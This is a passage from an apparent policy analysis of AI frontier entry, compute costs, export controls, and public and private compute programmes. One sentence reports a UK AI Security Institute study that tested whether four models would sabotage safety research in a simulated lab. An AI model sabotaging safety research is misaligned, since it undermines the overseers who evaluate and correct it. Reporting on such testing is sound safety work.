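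Public tests may overstate the abilities of newcomers' models, especially those with published weights. Epoch AI warns that developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively to well-known tests. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro partly on problems that DeepSeek could not have seen. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models that were two months old, but CAISI (2026) put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost half. On that estimate, Kimi K2.6 would be nine or ten months behind and would fail the six-month test.

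Moonshot's later Kimi K3 has the best claim to frontier status of any Chinese model. It ranked first in front-end coding by human preference, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, where some American models solved close to 90%, according to The Decoder. K3 cut the gap from six to nine months to three to five, according to the AI newsletter Interconnects. Mowshowitz was less impressed in *On Kimi K3*, because the model's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. The UK's AI Security Institute had already found the gap narrowing, with the best Chinese open-weight models lagging by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV.

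### Buying a way in

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, took the most expensive route to the frontier. It announced about $42 billion of funding between May 2024 and January 2026, some of it debt. It first rented Nvidia chips from Oracle, then built a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that opened in 2024 with 100,000 H100s. American export controls did not restrict its purchases, and it had about 620,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

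This brought xAI near the top but did not keep it there. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5. Both estimates are speculative. OpenAI released GPT-5 a month after Grok 4, and it scored higher. By the following April, xAI was eight months behind.

In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI, the best-funded American entrant since 2023. SpaceX now rents data centres to Anthropic, one of the companies xAI set out to overtake, but it still builds competitive models. On a test of tax work in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, its Grok 4.7 passed 5% of attempts, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and about half as many as the best Claude model, though one narrow test is weak evidence of general ability.

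Few founders could raise money on Musk's scale, so xAI's success shows only that the frontier was open to a very rich newcomer. Meta, an incumbent, used resources on that scale to catch up. In February 2026 its models were more than a year and a half behind the leaders' trend, but Muse Spark, released two months later, scored 154.6 on the index and was only about two months behind. None of the newcomers has recovered from so large a gap.

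### Training with less

DeepSeek and Moonshot came close to the frontier with far less compute. The table lists Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, with xAI's models and GPT-5 for comparison.

| Model | Released | Training compute in FLOP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.1 |
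| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 |

R1 and Grok 3 were released within a month of each other and scored almost the same, although Grok 3 had taken nearly 90 times as much compute. The comparison slightly favors DeepSeek, because R1 worked through problems step by step before answering and the tested version of Grok 3 did not. Later models also benefited from methods that other laboratories had already found.

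All three Chinese models in the table fall below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, though DeepSeek V4 Pro is only 3% below it, well within the likely error of the estimate. A law with a compute threshold would therefore have placed few duties on the entrants that trained most efficiently, even if they had been based in California or Brussels. Kimi K3 may exceed the threshold, since it has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

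#### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng, who ran the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in July 2023 with the fund's money. High-Flyer had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before October 2022, when the United States restricted their sale to China. DeepSeek used some of these chips in early work on its R1 model.

DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 US export controls, and the US government banned its export to China a year later. DeepSeek estimated that V3's final training run cost $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. That figure excludes earlier experiments, staff and the purchase of the chips. In early 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, many of them versions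 that Nvidia had sold lawfully in China.

DeepSeek's entry depended on chips that it or its parent bought before a ban or between one ban and the next. A Chinese company founded in 2026 would have no such stockpile. DeepSeek now also relies on outside money. It had raised billions by July 2026, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

#### Moonshot

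Yang Zhilin and others founded Moonshot in Beijing in March 2023. Alibaba, one of China's largest cloud companies, invested early, paying about $800 million for some 36% of the company. Part of the investment was reportedly in cloud credits. Moonshot had raised more than $1.5 billion by the end of 2025.

Moonshot trains partly on American chips that it rents in data centres outside China. This let Moonshot lawfully use newer chips than it could buy at home, but also left it exposed to a change in the rules.

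K3's pricing suggests that getting closer to the frontier has made Moonshot's models more expensive to run. The company charges $15 per million output tokens (the small pieces of text a model generates) for K3, compared with $4 for K2.6. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, puts the cost of a typical task at $0.94 with K3, $0.32 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. K3 was still much cheaper than Fable 5, which cost $2.75 per task, and scored within three points of it on the firm's index.

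### Backing from governments and large companies

State support is the hardest route to separate from the others, because companies that receive it also raise private money and train models efficiently. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that the spread of Chinese open-weight models was a deliberate strategy "backed by state policy and capital". It also found that much of the apparent progress depended on capabilities extracted from American models. If the committee is right, DeepSeek and Moonshot are poor evidence of what a start-up could do without state support.

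Z.ai has clearer links to the state than either. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019, so it is not a newcomer since 2023. Funds belonging to several Chinese cities have invested in it, and in January 2025 the United States put it on a trade blacklist. It listed in Hong Kong a year later. Its market value was $7 billion at the listing and $65 billion by mid-July, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier.

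Support of this kind has not kept Mistral near the frontier. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the company in Paris in 2023, and it raised about €2.8 billion in its first two and a half years. The chip-equipment maker ASML supplied €1.3 billion of that, and France's public investment bank is also a shareholder. Microsoft bought a small stake and sells Mistral's models through its cloud.

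Mistral Medium 3 was already eight months behind the frontier in May 2025, three months before the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, which makes it hard to blame the Act for that lag. The lag grew faster after August, and the Act might have contributed to this. Mistral's limited compute might have too, since the company raised less than a tenth as much money in total as xAI.

### Companies that stalled or changed aim

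Counting only DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral and xAI would make entry look easier than it was. The table lists other companies that set out to build leading models and raised large sums from 2023 onwards. Two of them, Inflection and Adept, were founded in 2022.

| Company | Money raised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | $1.3 billion in one round in June 2023 | Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff in March 2024 |
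| Adept | $350 million in March 2023 | Amazon hired its founders and part of its team in June 2024 |
| 01.AI | Several hundred million dollars | Stopped training the largest models and moved that team into a joint laboratory with Alibaba |
| Baichuan | About $700 million in 2024 | Turned to medical AI |
| Safe Superintelligence | $3 billion by April 2025 | Uses Google's chips; a co-founder left for Meta in 2025; no model released by the end of that year |
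| Thinking Machines | $2 billion in July 2025 | Sells tools for adapting open models and has begun releasing its own |
| Reflection | $2 billion in October 2025 | Set out to build American open-weight models, with Nvidia as lead investor |

Regulation does not appear to have driven out any of the first four. Adept said it would have had to spend much of its time raising money to keep training its own large models. 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, thought only the largest technology companies could afford the biggest models. Inflection had money and chips but too few users. Defenders of compute governance blame these costs of scale for concentration, and the costs were high before any of the frontier laws took effect.

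The buyers were incumbents in three of the four cases. Microsoft and Amazon hired the people they wanted without buying the companies, and Alibaba took on 01.AI's pretraining team. A stricter merger policy might have kept these companies independent for longer, but they would still have needed money for chips.

The newest laboratories have raised more money but have had less time. In November 2026 Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model that scored 20 on Artificial Analysis's index. Six developers had passed 50 on that index in July. Inkling 2 Mini is a small model and not a fair test of the company's best work, but it does not show that the company has reached the frontier. Safe Superintelligence depends on Google for chips, and Nvidia has invested in both Thinking Machines and Reflection. If any of these laboratories succeeds, it will add a competitor to the market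 for models but leave the market for compute about as concentrated as before.

### The Chinese entrants and the controls

Export controls were the only part of compute governance aimed directly at some of these newcomers. Two of the four companies that came within six months of the leaders were Chinese, and both were founded after the first controls. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking described a growing number of Chinese companies near the open-weight frontier. A country cut off from the best chips can therefore still produce a company close to the best models, contrary to the simplest prediction about the controls.

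DeepSeek used older stocks of chips and chips that stayed legal for a time, Moonshot rented chips abroad, and both could learn from models that American companies had paid to develop. The export controls made each of these routes more expensive. Without the controls, DeepSeek and Moonshot might have matched the leading developers instead of trailing them by several months.

Two of the routes narrowed in the autumn of 2026. American developers improved their defences against distillation, and on 19 November the American rule on renting chips abroad took effect. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses overseas compute entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has little reason to exaggerate its difficulties,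 because it has told investors that it plans to list its shares in Hong Kong.

Suppose that Moonshot's models are four months behind the leaders at release, the middle of the range that Interconnects gives for K3, and fall another month behind each month until the next release. With six months between releases, the lag grows from four months to ten and averages seven. With a year between releases, it grows from four months to sixteen and averages ten, even if each new model starts as close to the leaders as before. If each release takes a year but brings only six months' worth of progress, as now, the lag at release grows from four months to ten and then to sixteen, and Moonshot would no longer pass the six-month test after a single delayed release.

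Z.ai has delayed GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, and expected the new chip rule to push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November Z.ai instead released a smaller model, built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the smaller model match others three or four times its size. If that is right, compute shortages may again push Chinese developers towards more efficient methods, as they seem to have done with DeepSeek.

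The delays would mostly benefit the closed American developers, whose prices K3 undercuts. They may also benefit Western open-weight companies such as Reflection and Mistral, which could take over customers who now use Chinese models. The November rule therefore entrenches the American leaders against their closest challengers from China, but may make room for challengers elsewhere. The rule is meant to slow Chinese developers, so its supporters would count entrenchment against them as a success.

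### What entry can and cannot show

Few rules on frontier models were in force before 2025, so the entry and exit of developers in 2023 and 2024 is weak evidence about the rules' effect. President Biden's reporting order is a partial exception. xAI was probably subject to it, because Musk announced in early January 2025, a few weeks before President Trump revoked the order, that Grok 3's main training stage had ended. But the order did not require developers to get permission to train, and xAI grew quickly while it was in force.

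The European duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not issue fines for breaching them until August 2026. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI was the only company founded since 2023 that had clearly trained a model above California's compute threshold when the state's law took effect in January 2026. xAI became part of SpaceX a month later. One company is too few to show whether the law makes entry harder.

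The rate of entry is also an insensitive measure, because only four newcomers came within six months of the leaders in the three years to mid-2026. If newcomers arrive at random at that average rate, there is a 24% chance of seeing two or fewer in the next three years. A rule that halved the rate of entry could therefore easily go unnoticed. Within three years, only a complete absence of newcomers would be convincing evidence of a change, since it has about a 2% chance of happening by luck.

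Lags and release dates would give an answer sooner, because every company produces several of them. Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July, so its next major model would normally appear around January 2027. A later date would not be enough to isolate the effect of the chip rule, because Moonshot also faces the distillation defences. Western open-weight developers are a useful comparison because they face the same defences but can still rent chips freely. If Moonshot's release interval grew from six months to twelve and the Western developers' interval grew from six to eight, the chip rule would explain about four of Moonshot's six extra months, provided that both groups had relied equally on distillation. Chinese developers may have relied on it more, in which case the chip rule would explain less of the delay.

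The most useful data on safety laws would come from companies that cross a threshold after 2026. Researchers could compare how fast a company's lag behind the leaders shrank in the year before and the year after it became subject to California's or New York's law. They could also compare how long European users wait for a newcomer's model after its American release with how long they wait for OpenAI's and Google's models. A newcomer that regularly reached Europe three months late, while the leaders launched everywhere on the same day, would be better evidence of entrenchment than another year without a new developer like xAI.

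## Whether public compute can offset the leaders' advantage

Most of the companies that have come close to the frontier since 2023 got their compute from a rich founder, a parent company or a cloud company that took shares in return. Several governments now give researchers and start-ups free or low-cost time on AI chips, partly to make them less dependent on the companies that own most of the hardware.

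### The programmes

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. It connects academics with computing time, data and models from federal agencies and, according to NSF, more than 25 private partners. GovExec (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. In September 2026 NSF began making NAIRR permanent by awarding the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run its portal and support its users. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators by then. Anthropic spends $35 million on computing and infrastructure about every eight hours, although the NAIRR award pays for staff and software rather than chips.

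California's CalCompute has no chips. The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, called for a consortium to design the public cloud, but that part takes effect only if lawmakers fund it (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). They left it out of the budget in May 2026. An outside group then formed the consortium with the approval of the state's Government Operations Agency (StateScoop, *California researchers are mapping public AI resources*, 2026). The group has sought donations to write the report that the law asked for by 1 January 2027 (Manifund, *CalCompute framework report research funding*).

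Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) runs publicly funded supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and opened in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and the older Dawn in Cambridge has 1,024 Intel chips, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. In January 2026 the science ministry, DSIT (2026), put the government's commitments at more than £2 billion, including over £1 billion to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030 and up to £750 million for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh.

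By October 2025, the European Union had chosen 19 sites for "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer with help for researchers and start-ups. The most powerful, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips. More are coming, including LUMI-AI in Finland, which a group led by the French state-owned company Bull won a €387 million contract to supply (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). In 2025 the European Commission also announced up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, which public and private investors would fund jointly.

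In the Indian government's programme, IndiaAI, private cloud companies supply the chips and the government pays part of the rent for approved users. By late 2025 the programme offered about 38,000 chips of various kinds at an average price of less than a dollar an hour.

### Converting them to one unit

UKRI, Britain's research funding agency, equates four GH200 chips with four H100s in its *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute*, so Isambard-AI's 5,448 GH200s equal 5,448 H100s. Dawn's Intel chips, each with about 84% of an H100's rated speed, add the equivalent of about 860 more. Even if Zenith, a newer AIRR machine, matched Isambard-AI, the British total would be less than 12,000 H100s.

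NAIRR's size is less certain because Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* gives its capacity as 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second, without stating the numerical precision of those operations. An H100 performs almost 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit ones, so NAIRR has the equivalent of about 3,800 H100s if the figure is for 16-bit numbers, or about 1,900 if it is for 8-bit numbers.

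For comparison, the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI estimated at about 946 megawatts. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips draws about 130 kilowatts, so that much power could run about 520,000 chips. Each has about 2.5 times the rated speed of an H100, so the site would hold about 1.3 million H100-equivalents if it used only GB200s.

| Programme or site | Running, in H100-equivalents | Announced, in H100-equivalents |
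|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | 1,900–3,800 | No total |
| CalCompute | 0 | 0 |
| UK AIRR, without Zenith | 6,300 | 126,000 by 2030 |
| EU AI factories | 24,000 in the largest machine | 1.25 million in five gigafactories |
| IndiaAI | About 38,000 | 20,000 more |
| Colossus 2 | 1.3 million | – |

The running public machines in the table add up to about 72,000 H100-equivalents, or between 5% and 6% of one private site. AI Tech Connect puts Isambard-AI at 5 megawatts, so Colossus 2 uses about 190 times as much power. The compute gap is larger, at about 240 times, because Colossus 2's chips are more efficient.

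The table leaves out machines that the US Energy Department runs for its own laboratories. One of them, Lux, opened at Oak Ridge in November 2026 (Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). The department has also announced Solstice, with 100,000 chips of the GB200's generation, or about 250,000 H100-equivalents. These machines are large enough to matter for science, but a start-up cannot simply apply to train a commercial model on them.

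The leaders' compute is also growing. AIRR's announced twentyfold expansion over five years means it would grow about 82% a year. If OpenAI's compute kept tripling every year, it would grow 243-fold over the same period, and AIRR would be about a twelfth as large relative to OpenAI as it is now. The gigafactories would make a bigger difference, but if all five opened tomorrow, together they would have about as much compute as Colossus 2 has today.

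### How a British project gets its chips

In July 2026 UKRI closed applications for 8 million chip-hours on Isambard-AI, about a sixth of what the machine could supply in a year running nonstop. Academics, companies and public bodies in the UK could apply. UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026) offered each project between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours over 6 or 12 months, for work in fields such as fusion energy, medicine and materials. Projects could start as early as 24 August, 38 days after the deadline.

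Each applicant reviews up to five proposals from a pool other than their own, so a harsh score cannot improve the reviewer's own ranking. UKRI rejects anyone who fails to deliver the reviews. Officials then sort the proposals into three tiers. They fund the top tier first and may draw lots for the middle tier until the hours run out. A lottery gives unknown applicants the same chance as famous ones, so it treats them better than American drug regulators did, who were slower with unfamiliar companies. But one criterion is previous use of AI chips, which favours applicants who already had access to some.

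Companies must also contribute their own money, because British law limits subsidies. Free compute may cover at most 70% of the cost of a small company's industrial research and 45% of its "experimental development", which is closer to a product. If a small company wins 1.4 million hours and officials value them at $2.74 each, the price neoclouds charged to rent H100s in October, the award is worth $3.8 million. The company must then spend about $1.6 million of its own on research or $4.7 million on development.

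AIRR also has smaller awards. The table combines UKRI's notices, including *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, with an OECD summary and the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

| Route | Most hours per project | Time to use them | Chips that this keeps busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, for beginners and tests | 10,000 | 3 months | 5 |
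| Rapid Access, for small companies | 20,000 | 3 months | 9 |
| Innovator, closed in January 2026 | 150,000 | 6 months | 34 |
| Open access | 1.4 million | 12 months | 160 |
| Sovereign AI, for start-ups the state invests in | 1 million | 12 months (assumed) | 114 |

The consultancy London Economics evaluated AIRR's first phase for the government. According to Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, it called the speed of construction "remarkable" and counted 414 projects at 43 universities. About two-fifths of users said access had led to new innovations, products or services. This is encouraging, but users were judging something they had received free, and the survey had no comparison group. A companion study estimated a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending on AI compute. Neither result shows whether any user became a stronger competitor to the leading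 developers.

UKRI could get better evidence from its own lottery. Middle-tier winners and losers differ only by luck, so researchers could compare the two groups' publications, funding and sales a few years later. The call may have produced too few companies for a clear answer, but repeated calls would add more.

#### Idle chips and long queues

Isambard-AI was mostly idle in its early months. Between January and early June 2025, before the full machine opened, almost 60 projects used about 100,000 chip-hours (TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used*). The first phase had 160 chips, which could have supplied about 580,000 chip-hours in that time, so the projects used roughly a sixth of its capacity. New machines often need months of testing, but by July 2026 about 1,000 projects had used Isambard-AI, and its director said that demand had exceeded expectations (University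 of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*).

Start-ups account for much of the new demand. *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), from Sovereign AI, the state's investment fund for AI companies, reports more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million chip-hours. Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million in a year. Sovereign AI responded by doubling the compute for its start-ups. Applicants who pay nothing will ask for more than they would buy, so 67 million is an upper limit on need. Still, London Economics found that capacity, though sufficient during its study, had begun to constrain demand.

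Forecasts of national demand are much less reliable. Salmon reports an estimate by the consultants Technopolis that Britain already uses the equivalent of 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, and that national facilities meet about 15% of the demand for advanced compute. Fifteen per cent of 33 billion is about 5 billion hours, roughly ninety times what Isambard-AI and Dawn could supply together. The two figures must refer to different things, and a government should not use either to decide how large a machine to build.

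### Training frontier models

The leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP to train, which is at least 140 million hours on H100s. Isambard-AI would need almost three years to supply that at top speed, and nearly nine at a third of that speed, which is closer to normal practice. Colossus 2, also running at a third of top speed, could do it in about two weeks. By this standard, no public programme now running can give a newcomer enough compute to train a frontier model.

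Efficient followers need much less compute than the leaders. Isambard-AI could supply the 2.8 million chip-hours of DeepSeek V3's final run in three weeks, and AIRR's largest award covers half that amount. A government that wanted a national equivalent of DeepSeek could therefore provide the compute for the final run if it gave one developer the whole machine and made the other users wait. The experiments before the final run would take far more compute.

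IndiaAI similarly allotted the start-up Sarvam 4,096 H100s for six months, about 18 million chip-hours, or more than six times what DeepSeek used for its V3 run. In February 2026 Sarvam released models with up to 105 billion parameters, which are strong in Indian languages but well behind the leading American models. Sarvam lacked DeepSeek's earlier years of experiments, and six months of public compute could not make up for them.

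One European gigafactory, with 250,000 H100-equivalents, could train a model of today's leading size in about ten weeks if one developer had exclusive use of it. But the leaders will be training larger models by the time it opens, and they use most of their research compute for experiments. Gigafactories might still keep a company such as Mistral a few months closer to the frontier, but governments would have to concentrate the chips in one or two companies, which would then have the kind of privileged access that critics of compute governance object to.

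### Research and safety testing

Most academic research needs tens or hundreds of chips, which existing programmes can supply. University College London used Isambard-AI to train language models that cover Welsh, Scots Gaelic and Cornish, and a Bristol team used it to train a system that detects illness in dairy cows from video (University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*). The leading developers would have little commercial reason to do either project, so public compute is useful for such work whatever its effect on competition.

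Public compute can also help outsiders check the leaders. AI Tech Connect describes Isambard-AI as the main evaluation machine of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government. In one study, the institute placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory and tested whether they would sabotage safety research across 270 scenarios. This partly answers the worry that only the large laboratories have the means to write the tests.

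However, the four models in that study were closed, so the institute could run them only with their developers' cooperation. If METR spent OpenAI's $400,000 of credits on running OpenAI's models after the Hugging Face break-in, public chips could not have replaced those credits, because OpenAI keeps the weights private. Public compute makes researchers independent of the leaders only for work on open models, unless a law also requires developers to give testers access.

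In a November 2026 report, California's Government Operations Agency recommended that CalCompute support independent safety tests, funded by a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to outside verifiers. If five developers each paid verifiers $10 million a year, which is far above published estimates, a 10% surcharge would raise $5 million, enough to rent about 200 H100s for a year. That would support useful research, but like other fixed costs, the surcharge would weigh most on the smallest developers that the law covers.

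### Start-ups

A million free chip-hours from Sovereign AI would save a start-up about $2.7 million at October's prices and spare it a deposit, which is substantial help for a company with a few million pounds in the bank. The average application to the programme was for about 335,000 hours, enough to run 38 chips for a year. Companies of this size are building drug-discovery tools, specialised models and security products rather than rivals to GPT-6.

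Public compute stops being enough just as a start-up begins to threaten an incumbent. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs at least 14 times the compute in Sovereign AI's maximum award. A start-up that outgrows its award has to find a cloud company that will rent it thousands of chips, perhaps in exchange for shares, as Anthropic and Mistral did. The programme may therefore increase the number of young AI companies without increasing the number that stay independent, much as biotechnology did in the drug industry.

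A larger award would postpone this problem but leave fewer awards to give. With 48 million hours a year, Isambard-AI could give 48 start-ups a million hours each, or give three start-ups enough for a 10^26 run at full efficiency. Officials who choose three companies can make serious mistakes, and the applicants with the best political connections may have an advantage.

### Whether the money returns to the leaders

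Public programmes mostly buy their compute from the companies whose power they hope to reduce. Nvidia supplies Isambard-AI's chips and most of JUPITER's computing power, and Microsoft contributes resources to NAIRR. Critics can fairly ask whether these programmes subsidise the incumbents.

Public compute spending is too small to add noticeably to Nvidia's revenue. Britain's whole £2 billion commitment, spread over several years, is about $2.6 billion at $1.30 to the pound. Even if Nvidia received all of it, that would equal 2.4% of its data-centre sales from August to October 2026. During a shortage, the more serious harm is to other customers, since a government with perfect credit may take a start-up's or neocloud's place in the queue for chips.

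Governments can also support other suppliers by buying from them. Dawn uses Intel's chips and Lux uses AMD's. On 7 December 2026 the British government awarded contracts worth £146.8 million to three British chip developers, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, and plans to put their systems into AIRR (EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026)). The contracts give each company an early customer, which is hard for a new chipmaker to find. If the chips perform badly, though, AIRR's users will also be worse off.

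When a government buys cloud credits from Microsoft or Google, it can strengthen a company that competes with the people receiving help. Their software and data are already on that company's systems when the credits run out, so they may stay as customers. Buying Nvidia chips for a public machine strengthens a chip supplier, which is paid once and does not decide who uses the machine.

### Owned machines or vouchers

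Owning compute can cost a government less than renting it. According to the OECD, the British government has committed over £350 million to Isambard-AI and Dawn by 2030. If both machines run for five years and users keep them 80% busy, they will supply about 221 million H100-hours for about £1.58 (just over $2) an hour. Neoclouds were charging $2.74 in October. But if users took only a sixth of the capacity, as they did in Isambard-AI's first months, each hour used would cost nearly $10.

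An owned machine also becomes outdated. In the year to November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the main world ranking of supercomputers, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. With vouchers, users can always rent the newest compute, and the government can start or stop the programme quickly.

Vouchers are weakest during a shortage, when prices rise and new customers may find nothing to rent. Donated compute has the same problem, because the donor could sell the hours it gives away. According to NSF, the neocloud Voltage Park gave NAIRR a million H100-hours, enough to run 114 chips for a year. That was generous for a small company, but NAIRR cannot plan a ten-year research programme around such gifts.

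A voucher that users can spend with any provider would entrench the hyperscalers less than credits from one of them. A government could also restrict the voucher to neoclouds and other smaller providers. India's programme is close to this, since it spreads its orders over many private suppliers. Its users pay part of the price, which gives them a reason not to waste compute.

In November the University of California signed another agreement with OpenAI to give students ChatGPT, while the state's community colleges asked for $21 million to build a more independent AI network that they said would cost much less than commercial services. The university system is considering something similar, according to KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026). Even an unfinished public alternative can help colleges negotiate with a commercial provider if the provider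 believes they might use it.

### Duties on private clouds

Governments could also change how existing cloud providers treat their customers. Network and utility law, which Narechania and Sitaraman recommend for AI, includes a duty not to discriminate, separation of businesses, and rules that make switching easier.

A duty not to discriminate would make a cloud company serve rivals on the same terms as its own AI laboratory. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, its laboratory wants 80,000 and a rival developer wants 50,000. Without this duty, the company might fill its laboratory's order and leave the rival 20,000. If it had to fill the same share of each order, 77%, the laboratory would get about 61,500 chips and the rival 38,500. The rival's gain of about 18,500 chips is more than any public programme in the table now offers one developer.

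The hard part of requiring cloud companies to treat similar customers equally is deciding which customers are similar. Cloud companies offer discounts for large prepaid contracts, and a regulator that allowed those discounts would leave a start-up paying more than OpenAI. The requirement would also not cover Meta's data centres unless lawmakers made Meta rent them out. A company that has to share its chips may also build fewer, although hyperscalers would still want compute for their other businesses.

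Separating cloud businesses from AI laboratories removes the motive to discriminate against rival laboratories. If Google had to sell its cloud business, the new owner would have no laboratory of its own to favour. The 1984 break-up of AT&T, which separated the local telephone networks from the long-distance business, is an encouraging precedent. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% to about half in little more than a decade, though equal-access rules also helped.

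Cloud companies have financed some of the challengers to the leading AI developers. Amazon and Google invested heavily in Anthropic when it was much smaller than OpenAI. A law barring cloud companies from developing AI models or investing in companies that do might have left OpenAI with one fewer serious competitor. Lawmakers could instead allow minority investments but forbid investors from demanding exclusive use of their clouds.

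Easier switching is the mildest remedy, and the European Union has already adopted it. Since September 2025, its Data Act has required cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor, and from January 2027 it bans switching charges. This will help ordinary businesses more than AI developers. At five cents a gigabyte, moving a petabyte of training data costs $50,000, which is little compared with a $100 million training run. Developers stay because they have signed long contracts or written their software for one company's chips. Switching is also of little use while no other provider has spare chips.

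The advantage of all these duties is that they affect so much compute. The five largest American hyperscalers held about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A rule that moved 1% of that to entrants would give them about 142,000, more than AIRR is due to have in 2030 after its twentyfold expansion. The companies would also keep replacing the chips with newer ones, as they do for their own use.

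But a right to equal terms does little for people who cannot pay. Five thousand H100s for a year would still cost about $120 million, and no cloud company has a commercial reason to give a Cornish language project free compute. Lawmakers could require each hyperscaler to reserve 1% of its chips for researchers and start-ups at a public rate. At October's prices those chips would rent for about $3.4 billion a year, more than Britain has committed to public compute over several years. Taxpayers would have to cover the discount, or the hyperscalers would recover it from their other customers, including entrants just too large to qualify.
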